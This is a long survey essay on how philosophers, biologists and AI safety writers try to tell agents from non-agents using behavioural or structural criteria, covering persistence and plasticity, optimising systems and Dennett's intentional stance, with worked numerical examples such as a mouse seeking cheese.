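# Identifying agents from behavioural or structural data: criteria and their failures

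## What is being asked, and the cases used to test the answers

An agent, as philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers use the word, is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Almost everyone agrees on the clear cases, such as that people and dogs are agents and rivers are not, but nobody has stated a generally accepted rule for telling them apart. This is a practical problem for someone who has a record of what a system did, or a diagram of its parts, and must decide whether to model it as pursuing goals. A criterion for agency is a rule for making that decision from the data.

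Whether something is an agent affects how we should respond to it. Ferrero writes in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* that it would be a mistake to dodge a dog that is chasing you as if it were a flying ball. The dog turns when you turn, while a thrown ball keeps to its path. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise the same problem for AI safety. A system that competently pursues a goal may go on pursuing it in situations its designers never anticipated, so it would be useful to know which systems pursue goals. The AI industry's vocabulary is little help. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) collects conflicting definitions from companies and textbooks, including a 1999 textbook whose author already reported that no universally accepted definition existed. Bent proposes a list of minimum requirements,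 but one of them is goal-directed behaviour, which itself needs a test.

### The mouse and the cheese

An example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) helps define the terms. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes left or right.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history of observations. Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on; that is its policy. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the system is said to prefer: here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the policy makes each outcome:

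0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 1, one that always walks away scores −1, and one that is equally likely to do either scores 0. These numbers are part of the observer's model of the mouse, and the mouse need not know them.

Kenton and colleagues use a similar mouse but put ice under it, so that it lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. A mouse that chooses the cheese side with probability 0.8 now gets the cheese with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and its expected utility drops to 0.3, though its policy hasn't changed. A mouse that always chose the cheese side but slipped 35% of the time would get the cheese equally often, so the success rate alone doesn't show how much of the result is due to the mouse's policy and how much to the ice.

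Most tasks take more than one move and are usually described as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A discount factor between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose the mouse starts in the third of five squares, with cheese in the fifth and no ice. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step after the first. Going straight there takes two moves and is worth 0.9. Stepping left and then turning back takes four moves and is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The optimal policy is to go right from every square. If the mouse cannot see where it is and can only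 smell the direction of the cheese, the process is partially observable, and the mouse has to choose based on what it has smelled so far.

### Agency, goals and minds

Whether the mouse is an agent, what its goal is, and whether it has a mind are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a system's goal from a record of its actions by finding the utility function those actions fit best. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, observe that such methods can recover a person's intentions from their movements without showing whether the mover should be classed as an agent. The methods assume that it is one. Applied to the moves of the coin-flipping mouse, they would still return whichever utility function fits least badly. MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction between which goal a system is optimising and how far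 it is optimising one at all.

Conversely, one may be sure that the mouse is an agent but have little idea of its goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or anything that would stave off hunger, and whether it means to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Trials with one piece of cheese in one maze are consistent with all of these goals.

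Whether a system has a mind is harder to separate from whether it is an agent, and philosophers disagree about whether the two questions can be separated at all. *Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they are not separate for an instrumentalist such as Daniel Dennett, who ties both agency and mental states to success in prediction. They are separate for realists, who hold that a system has beliefs only if it has internal states with the right content. Shea's *Representation and Agency* therefore uses "outcome-directedness" for what behaviour alone can show and "goal-directedness" for behaviour that real internal representations produce. "Goal-directedness" more commonly has a broader sense, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised towards some outcome, whatever goes on inside the system. Feeling and moral standing are further still from the question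 of agency. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) would describe two systems with the same informational properties in the same terms, whatever their material, but they add that this implies nothing about moral equivalence.

### The standard theory and what it fits badly

The default account of agency in philosophy comes mainly from Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s and 1970s. *Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. This desire and belief make sense of the trip from Larry's point of view, and on Davidson's theory they also cause it. The causal condition is needed because Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair of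 states would make sense of the trip, but only the haircut pair explains it, because only that pair got him to go. Later versions of the theory put an intention between the reasons and the movement. On this view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which means it is organised so that its desires, beliefs and intentions cause the movements that suit them, in the right way.

The last four words have caused most of the theory's problems. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief have caused the matching movement, but he has not done anything. One family of repairs requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances, so that if the climber had been acting, he would have done something different on noticing a safety latch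 at his hip. A record of the actual fall does not contain this information, because that situation never arose.

The theory also has trouble with anything other than adult human beings. Davidson held that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which he thought animals lack, and it seems to follow that a cat stalking a bird is not acting. Few philosophers now accept this. Some hold that simple perceptual representations are enough for agency. Others argue from experiments that chimpanzees can plan. There is also a developmental objection, to which I find no good answer in Davidson. If infants and our evolutionary ancestors were not agents of any kind, it is hard to see how full human agency could have developed.

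The theory also has trouble with simpler organisms. Some biologists and philosophers count bacteria as minimal agents, although nobody supposes that a bacterium represents its goals. The theory can't classify machines until someone settles what it takes for an artefact to have a belief, which is among the most disputed questions in the philosophy of mind. Groups raise the same difficulty. Companies set prices and trade unions call strikes, but it is unclear where their desires would be. Christian List and Philip Pettit avoid this problem with a looser, functional test. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Companies and churches can pass this test. Whether a thermostat's dial set to 20 degrees counts as a motivating state depends on how broadly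 one defines the term.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, traces these difficulties to the choice of starting point, since philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms. The thinner accounts do not require an agent to have beliefs and desires, and use criteria that an observer can check.

### What an observer can have to go on

The most limited evidence is a single trajectory, a step-by-step record of what the system observed and did. Ten trials in which the mouse goes to the cheese every time are fairly strong evidence of this kind, since a mouse choosing by coin flip would do that only once in 1,024 attempts. But a trajectory covers only the situations that happened to come up, and luck can affect the result. Kagan and colleagues give the example of poker, where the best player at the table may lose because of bad cards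 but would probably have won with different ones.

An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what else changes. For example, an experimenter can move the cheese on a single trial, or change where it usually lies and run enough trials for the mouse to learn of the change. The resulting data describe what the system would do if something were different. Such data are easy to collect for a program in a simulator, but close to guesswork for a company or a species.

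An observer may also know the system's internal structure, such as the wiring of a nervous system, the weights of a neural network, or a map of which variables affect which. Kagan and colleagues think that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. They argue that if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it becomes the criterion for agency by default, and a system that merely mimics an agent well will pass. The objection is fair, but structural tests can also be circular. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss probes, which are classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. Researchers train probes on examples of systems they already take to be goal-directed, and someone must have chosen those examples by another criterion.

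A behavioural criterion uses only what a system does or would do, given its inputs and surroundings. A structural criterion uses the system's internal organisation or its place in a network of causes. Interventions can be used with either, because they help show both what a system would do and what causes what.

### Ways of getting it wrong

A false positive is a non-agent that a criterion counts as an agent. One example is Rajcic and Søgaard's "cheese-craving stone", in which a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so it trivially makes the best of its options and would pass any test that required only that.

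A false negative is an agent that a criterion fails to count as one. For example, a criterion that requires optimal behaviour excludes the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues build their measure around every attainable level of competence.

In a boundary error, the criterion correctly indicates that an agent is present but identifies the wrong part, whole or process as that agent. When a trained program plays chess well, the goal of winning might belong to the program, to the training process that shaped it or to the firm that ran the training. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, holds that an observer has to pick out an entity before looking for its goals, because an observer who doesn't know what counts as the same entity from one moment to the next has no single sequence of perceptions and actions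 to examine for a goal. Picking out an entity is not enough to show that it is an agent, since a soap bubble also holds together over time and Biehl does not count it as one.

Calling any of these an error assumes that we know the right answer. That assumption is safe for people and stones. For borderline systems, the judgement is only as reliable as the intuition behind it, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is an objective fact to get wrong. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

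### Seven test cases

Seven cases, several of them old standards, put the criteria under strain in different places.

- A falling stone. Thrown from a cliff, it follows a parabola and ends up on the ground, as it does from any other cliff.
- A marble in a bowl. Released anywhere on the side, it rolls about and settles at the bottom, and after a push it settles there again. Ferrero has systems of this sort in mind in warning that a physical tendency towards equilibrium can look like persistence in pursuit of an aim.
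- A thermostat. It switches a heater on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain a description in terms of beliefs and desires; Kagan and colleagues think that most people would refuse to call it a true agent.
- A rock that blocks a pipe. In Kenton and colleagues' example it happens to be exactly the right size to stop the water, and no other rock would do the job better.
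- A game-playing network that does no search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. One of those networks, the policy network, takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move. Orseau and colleagues point out that it plays at a high level even with the search switched off.
- A giant lookup table. This is a stored list that pairs every possible input history with an output, with no computation between them. Its entries could copy the behaviour of any agent one likes over a fixed number of steps. The size is the catch: with only two possible inputs per step, a table covering twenty steps already needs 2,097,150 entries.
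- An animal that pursues its goal badly. Imagine a mouse with a poor nose that is after the cheese but reaches it on only six trials out of ten. A mouse moving at random would do at least that well about 38% of the time.

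## Persistence and plasticity: goal-directedness in behaviour

Under the oldest behavioural criterion for agency, a system has a goal if it gets back on course after a disturbance and reaches the same end from many starting points. The criterion came out of engineering work during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, identifies it as the source of Wiener's idea that purposeful systems act to reduce the gap between their present state and a target.

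### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour using only an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its own output. It is passive if that energy comes straight from the input, as when someone throws a stone, or if the energy stays outside the object throughout. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition, and neither does a gun, because people can fire it at random.

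On this account, purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, in which signals from the goal indicate how far off the object is and the object acts to reduce that error. Suppose a machine is 8 degrees off its target and each correction removes half the error. The errors run 8, 4, 2, 1. If each correction is two and a half times the size of the error, they run 8, −12, 18, −27, and the machine swings further past the target each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed very similar swings in patients with cerebellar disease when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, and suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

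Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* called the essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues highly original and provocative, but criticised it. An obvious weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted". An observer can interpret a falling stone as directed to the ground, and the stone does end up in a definite spatial relation to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was "operationally largely meaningless". They defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action, in which someone who decides to drink selects the purpose and the muscles follow automatically. This defence is odd because it relies on a choice made inside the object, which their method leaves out.

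In practice the energy condition does most of the excluding. The stone and the marble in the bowl are both passive, so the question of their purpose never comes up. Without that condition the marble would be hard to keep out, because the slope pushes it back towards the bottom, and pushes harder the further out it is. Fill the bowl with syrup, so that the marble creeps and never overshoots, and write x for its distance from the bottom. Near the bottom its motion follows

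dx/dt = −kx

where k is a constant. Now let x be the difference between a room's temperature and 20 degrees, and let a heating and cooling unit work in proportion to that difference. Ignoring heat lost through the walls, the equation is the same. Nobody could tell from the two records alone which system was the marble.

An object's energy source is a poor test of whether its behaviour is purposeful. The 1943 paper classes a soaring bird's flight as passive because the bird uses energy that stays in the air around it. A vulture gliding down to a carcass therefore doesn't count as purposeful, which is a false negative. A thermostat on its own controls energy that flows elsewhere, so it passes only if the observer counts the heater and its fuel as part of the object.

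### The two conditions

Philosophers of science dropped the energy condition and kept the pattern. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required flexibility: had the circumstances been different, the system would have behaved differently, in a way that still suited the target. Richard Braithwaite (1953) emphasised the variety of circumstances in which a system attains its goal. Ernest Nagel, in work from 1961 to 1979, combined the two ideas and added a requirement about mechanism. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises the resulting conditions:

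- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on the way to that outcome. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

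Neither condition mentions goals, desires or intentions, which was the attraction. If they work, they explain purpose in terms of ordinary causes.

A falling stone shows plasticity but not persistence. It reaches the ground from any cliff, but if a ledge interrupts its fall, it stays there. A gust of wind that moves the stone sideways does not count as a disturbance in the required sense, because the stone would have landed anyway.

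The thermostat satisfies both. Set to 20 degrees, it brings the room to about 20 whether the room starts at 12 or 18. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. On a cold enough night the heater can't keep up, but the definition requires compensation only within a range.

A marble in a bowl also shows plasticity and persistence. It comes to rest at the bottom whether it starts 3 cm to the left or 8 cm to the right, and if someone flicks it, the slope drives it back unless the flick sends it over the rim. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because the same is true of pendulums and of almost anything else that settles into a steady state. Nagel himself thought that calling all these systems goal-directed would make the concept superfluous. Adding the requirement that people take an interest in where a system ends up doesn't solve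 the problem. As Bedau points out, undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody has ever taken an interest in, and caring where a marble comes to rest does not give it a goal.

### Nagel's independence requirement

Nagel's solution was to require that the variables controlling a goal-directed system be independent. Two variables are independent in his sense if, within certain limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the other at the same moment.

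This seems to exclude the marble. When it is 5 cm from the bottom, gravity and the slope at that point determine the force that pushes it back. With the thermostat, by contrast, the heater could physically be either on or off when the room is at 17 degrees.

But a working thermostat rules out one of those combinations, because it turns the heater on when the room is at 17 degrees. Read strictly, the requirement excludes the thermostat too, along with every other system that reliably corrects its errors. Nagel therefore discounted any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up and so regulate its speed. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Since no law of nature links the two, the link must come from the way the machine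 is built.

Bedau replies that if we shatter the bowl, nothing pushes a displaced marble back to the centre. The tie between displacement and restoring force therefore also came from the way the system was built, and the marble meets the requirement. I think this defeats the requirement in principle. In both systems the correction depends on laws of nature together with a particular structure. Nagel can separate the two only by treating the linkage as part of the machine and the bowl as part of the background.

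Bedau tries several other readings of the requirement, with no better luck.

| Reading of the requirement | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Admits a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it |
| At least two restoring forces, independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the blood's water content at about 90%, since each responds to the blood and not to the other |
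| Deflecting forces are independent of restoring forces | Excludes most working goal-directed systems, which keep the two in balance |
| The same, ignoring any balance that the system itself creates | Admits the marble in the bowl |
| The causal link between deflection and correction is not simple and direct | Admits any pendulum with enough extra machinery |

For the last of these, he imagines a very complicated system that still has no goal. A pendulum hangs from another pendulum in a gravity-free chamber, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the length of its rubber band depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

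Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If the same marble and bowl served as an organ of balance inside an animal, the marble's movements would contribute to a goal, although they would follow the same laws. This test sorts the standard examples well, but nobody can apply it to a record of behaviour without first deciding what has interests and what serves them. It also has trouble with harmful pursuits. A moth flying into a flame benefits nobody, yet its flight looks more goal-directed than the marble's roll. Bedau grants that the proposal needs qualification.

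### Goals that are absent and goals that are surplus

The examples so far all reach their goals, but many goal-directed systems don't, and some couldn't. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recount an objection that Israel Scheffler raised in 1959. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but an object that doesn't exist sends out no signals, so feedback from the goal can't have guided the search. Scheffler's more everyday example is a cat crouching at a mousehole. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse to guide the cat's behaviour or for the cat to catch.

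One could stop requiring that the behaviour succeed, but then it is unclear what the goal is. A cat's crouch is equally consistent with hunting a mouse and hunting a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

Successful systems also have surplus goals if persistence and plasticity are enough for having a goal. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps the butter on the table soft and the mercury in a wall thermometer at a certain height. It does so from any starting temperature and despite open windows, so it is as plastic and persistent about the butter as about the air. Ordinary records of the room don't show which of these is the goal. Moving the butter to the fridge would, since the thermostat would do nothing about it. Causal criteria of agency test for goals with interventions of this kind, which change what the heater's action brings about.

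The usual reply to Scheffler is that the cat is after a mouse if it would have chased and caught one had one appeared. Tugby shows that this account has the same problem as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen under a given stimulus.

- The test itself can remove the goal. Suppose that the cat's owner would offer it salmon at the very moment a mouse appeared. The cat would abandon the mouse, although it was waiting for one until then.
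- Something outside the system can block the outcome. A hawk may be hunting to kill in a place where odd shadows always throw off its aim. It would wound its prey every time, and an observer would conclude that wounding was the goal.
- The counterfactual can be true of things that are not the goal. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, had one appeared, but it was not crouching there for cream.

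Considering only cases in which the cat keeps its present psychological state partly solves the first problem. One might address the second by adding "provided that there are no obstacles", but a complete list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is instead defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the claim that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles becomes trivially true.

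Some philosophers conclude that the goal must be an internal representation, which a cat can have even when the mousehole is empty. This account suits cats better than thermostats, which do not obviously represent a goal. Tugby prefers to explore the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of certain systems, which explains the counterfactuals rather than reducing to them. If so, persistence and plasticity are still evidence of a goal, but they do not define what it is to have one.

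### Measuring persistence and plasticity

In 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea revived the subject by looking for a structure that goal-directed systems share, instead of trying to define goal-directedness. He proposed that each system moves within a larger "field" that directs it. For a bacterium the field is the chemical gradient around its food, and for someone feeling for a light switch in the dark it is the surface of the wall. This account may cover some cases where the goal is missing, since the wall would still guide the hand if the switch had been removed. It is harder to see what field guides the search for the Grail. McShea and Babcock have since developed the account in a series of papers.

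Lee and McShea turned the two conditions into measurements. Persistence is how much more often than chance a system moves towards its goal:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Persistence is P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R), where N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would go towards the goal, given the layout of the space. P is 1 for a system that always moves towards the goal and 0 for one that does so only as often as chance. If each choice counts as one move, the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has a persistence of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. The mouse with the poor nose, which succeeded on six trials out of ten, has a persistence of 0.2. Plasticity is 1/S, where S is the slope of the line relating path length to starting distance. If starting one unit further away adds one unit to the path, plasticity is 1; if it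 adds four, plasticity is 0.25.

They tried this on *E. coli* swimming up a gradient of an attractant. In a typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves (52.3%) went the right way, giving a persistence of only 0.045. In 40 further trials, a person touched a grid with one finger to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate. Between three and four units from the source, 85 of 120 moves were good. Because of the grid and its edges, a random mover would have made good moves 44% of the time, so the person's persistence was 0.48.

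The ranking reversed for plasticity, with the bacteria scoring 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the choice of goal line, and the person scoring 0.18. Lee and McShea stress that the set-ups were too different to compare the species. The bacterial figures also include only the swimmers that reached the line. Lee and McShea take the results to show that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly separate components. The first conclusion seems safe, but supporting the second requires measuring both persistence and plasticity in comparable conditions.

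The formulas do not identify goal-directed systems, as Lee and McShea acknowledge. In the bowl of syrup, the marble always moves towards the bottom and takes no longer a path than it needs to, so it gets a perfect 1 on both measures, higher than any of the animals. In a dry, nearly frictionless bowl, it spends almost half its time rolling away from the bottom, so its persistence drops to just above 0. An observer could also treat gravity as a background force and correct for it. Then even a marble with no goal would be certain to move downwards, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined. The measurements therefore depend on first deciding which influences are part of pursuing the goal and which are part of the surroundings.

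### Flint's optimising systems

In discussions of AI safety, Flint's *The ground of optimization* proposes a similar idea but treats the marble differently. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, it returns to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The basin is smaller than Flint says, though. He includes every number the computer can store, but the program minimises (x² − 2)², which is also zero at −1.414, and an estimate overwritten with −3 ends up there. It is therefore worth checking where the basin ends, even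 for a program only a few lines long.

Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push puts it into. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system. He holds that optimisation is a matter of degree and that the ball is a weak case, since a barrier across the slope is enough to stop it. If a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom is added, the system can cope with barriers as well.

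He also suggests asking whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target while leaving it equally robust. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot put the ball somewhere else, but if the ball were on its own, no such change would redirect it. This test separates the marble from the thermostat better than Nagel's independence requirement did, because a small turn of the dial gives the thermostat a new target, while changing the marble's target requires reshaping the bowl.

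One reader, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, objected that the essay's definition has no rule for how large the basin and the target set should be. Another pointed out that requiring robustness adds nothing to requiring a basin, because a system pushed to a new position within its basin is simply starting again from there. Likewise, in the older criterion, persistence is distinct from plasticity only when the disturbance changes something other than the system's position, as a barrier does. A third reader described a program that finds the minimum of a function in one step, by algebra. It seems to optimise, but it never moves gradually towards anything. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions count any system with an attractor as an optimiser, although optimisation interests people because it is unusual or impressive.

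### The bottle cap and the missing agent

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan argues against a different definition, on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaving at random. A bottle cap counts as an optimiser of the water in the bottle, because far more water stays in with the cap than without it. The rock that blocks a pipe also meets the definition. One could object that a bottle cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser, so Filan adds the example of his liver, which is hard to describe in any terms. The definition counts his liver as an optimiser of his bank balance because he would earn nothing without it, but the liver is not trying to increase his bank balance.

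The test also misses real optimisers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. If a second thermostat takes over whenever the first one fails, removing the first makes no difference to the temperature, even though the first was controlling the heater.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. The definition excludes the rock in the pipe for the same reason. Flint treats the liver differently, as part of an optimising system made up of a person working to make money and the economy around them. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that does the optimising, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

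The definition does not need to answer the question because it applies only to whole systems. It requires a set of possible states, a tendency to move through them and a region where the system ends up. An observer can establish all of these without dividing the system into something that acts and something that it acts on. Some systems, such as trees, have no such division. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from losing branches, but no single part of it makes the rest grow. Its DNA does not qualify, because DNA does nothing without the cells around it.

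Perturbations can help to find the division between an agent and the object it acts on, where one exists. For example, if a robot is carrying a vase to a shelf and someone moves the vase, the robot fetches it. If someone cuts one wire in the robot instead, the vase stays where it is. Flint calls systems with this division dualistic. The test shows which part is fragile, but the fragile part need not be the agent. Liver damage can also stop a person from earning money, though the liver is not the agent.

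Filan draws the opposite lesson from the same cases. He wants a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that one could tell whether a program optimises by examining it before running it. In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested another way to get from whole systems back to their parts. On his definition, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimising system for the task. This gives the right answer for a robot and a vase. But it also implies that a healthy liver solves the task of making money, because giving one to someone too ill to work without it turns a system that could not make money into one that can.

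## The intentional stance: agency as predictive usefulness

Daniel Dennett judges agency by whether treating a system as an agent is a good way to predict what it will do, rather than by features of the path it takes, such as persistence and plasticity. He calls a system that passes this test an intentional system. Philosophers use "intentional" to describe states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are.

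### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the predictor takes the state of the circuits and applies the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. In practice, people use the physical stance for breakdowns, where simple physics can be enough, as in predicting that an unplugged computer won't make a move.

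From the design stance, the predictor assumes that every part works as designed, then traces the program's steps to predict what the system will do. What the parts are made of doesn't matter unless one of them is faulty.

The intentional stance is for machines whose programs are too complicated to follow, which in Dennett's view already included the best chess computers of 1971. The predictor works out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to play it. Like the design stance, this assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good.

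Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the general procedure:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a first approximation, these are all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have. For people and animals the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and goes on to whatever they believe will bring these about.
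4. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that it will go to the cheese, without knowing anything about mouse brains or the mouse's training. If it runs towards the cat, the predictor first asks whether it saw the cat, then whether it wanted something else more, and only then whether it is irrational. The procedure allows for false beliefs and strange desires, but the predictor must explain how the system acquired each one.

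Predictions from the intentional stance are often imprecise. Dennett estimates that in chess perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. Even if the stance does not single out one of these, it still rules out most of the legal moves.

### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. The obvious worry is that everything qualifies. His example is a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. The rock that blocks a pipe would qualify in the same way.

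Dennett replied in 1981 that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew it would do nothing, and made up a belief and a desire to fit. In *Get Real* (1994), he puts more weight on the word "voluminously". One successful prediction counts for almost nothing. An intentional system is one for which an observer can generate any number of different predictions from the same few beliefs and desires, most of them far better than chance. The stance yields the same prediction about the lectern every time. It yields a little more about a marble in a bowl, which heads for the bottom from wherever it starts, but elementary mechanics predicts that too and also predicts when the marble will arrive.

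Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but they have little definite content. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature. Dennett imagines adding eyes that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and makes its states more definitely about heat and the particular room it is in. Dennett sees no point in this series at which real belief begins.

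Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts talk of beliefs and desires only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A hungry animal may climb, dig or wait by a hole, using different muscles and nerves each time, but "it is after food" explains all three. The thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does. Bennett's condition matches most people's intuitions better than Dennett's, but it makes agency depend on how varied the mechanisms are, which an observer may not be able to tell from the behaviour.

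### When is a pattern real?

Intentional predictions often fail, which might suggest that beliefs and desires are only a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers this objection with printed pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to produce five black bars. It also corrupted some dots at random, from 1% in the cleanest picture to 50% in the worst.

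Sending someone a 900-dot picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which data are random if no description of them is appreciably shorter than the data. So a pattern is real if some description reproduces the data exactly in fewer bits than a dot-by-dot list. For the cleanest picture, such a description would be "bars ten dots wide, except at dots 57, 88" and so on.

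Dennett gives no totals, but they are easy to work out. It takes about 10 bits to say which of 900 dots is wrong. A more economical code takes advantage of how common the errors are, and needs only about 900 × H(p) bits for all of them together, where p is the proportion of wrong dots and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Proportion of wrong dots | Number wrong | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the economical code |
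|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few dozen bits more. Even so, with a quarter of the dots wrong, the description using bars is clearly shorter than 900 bits. With half the dots wrong, it saves nothing, and the picture has no bars in it, although the same program made it. A simple list of errors stops saving bits when 10% of the dots are wrong, so the test has to use the best possible description. Dennett accepts this, and counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone can find the shorter description.

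People seldom need the exact data. Someone who knows only "bars, with 25% of the dots wrong" can predict each new dot correctly three times out of four. Dennett thinks that we use beliefs and desires in the same way, as a simple description with a known error rate that takes so little effort to use that the mistakes are worth accepting. The test also limits how far a predictor can excuse failures, because a theory that adds a special explanation for every surprise soon becomes as long as the list of surprises.

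The example of the mouse and the cheese shows how much data this can require. Recording whether the mouse went towards the cheese in each of 1,000 trials takes 1,000 bits. If it does so with probability 0.8, a code that uses this probability needs about 722. If the mouse has a poor sense of smell and succeeds only 60% of the time, the code needs 971 bits, and the 29 bits saved might be fewer than the number needed to state the hypothesis. Over ten trials, the saving for this second mouse is less than a third of a bit.

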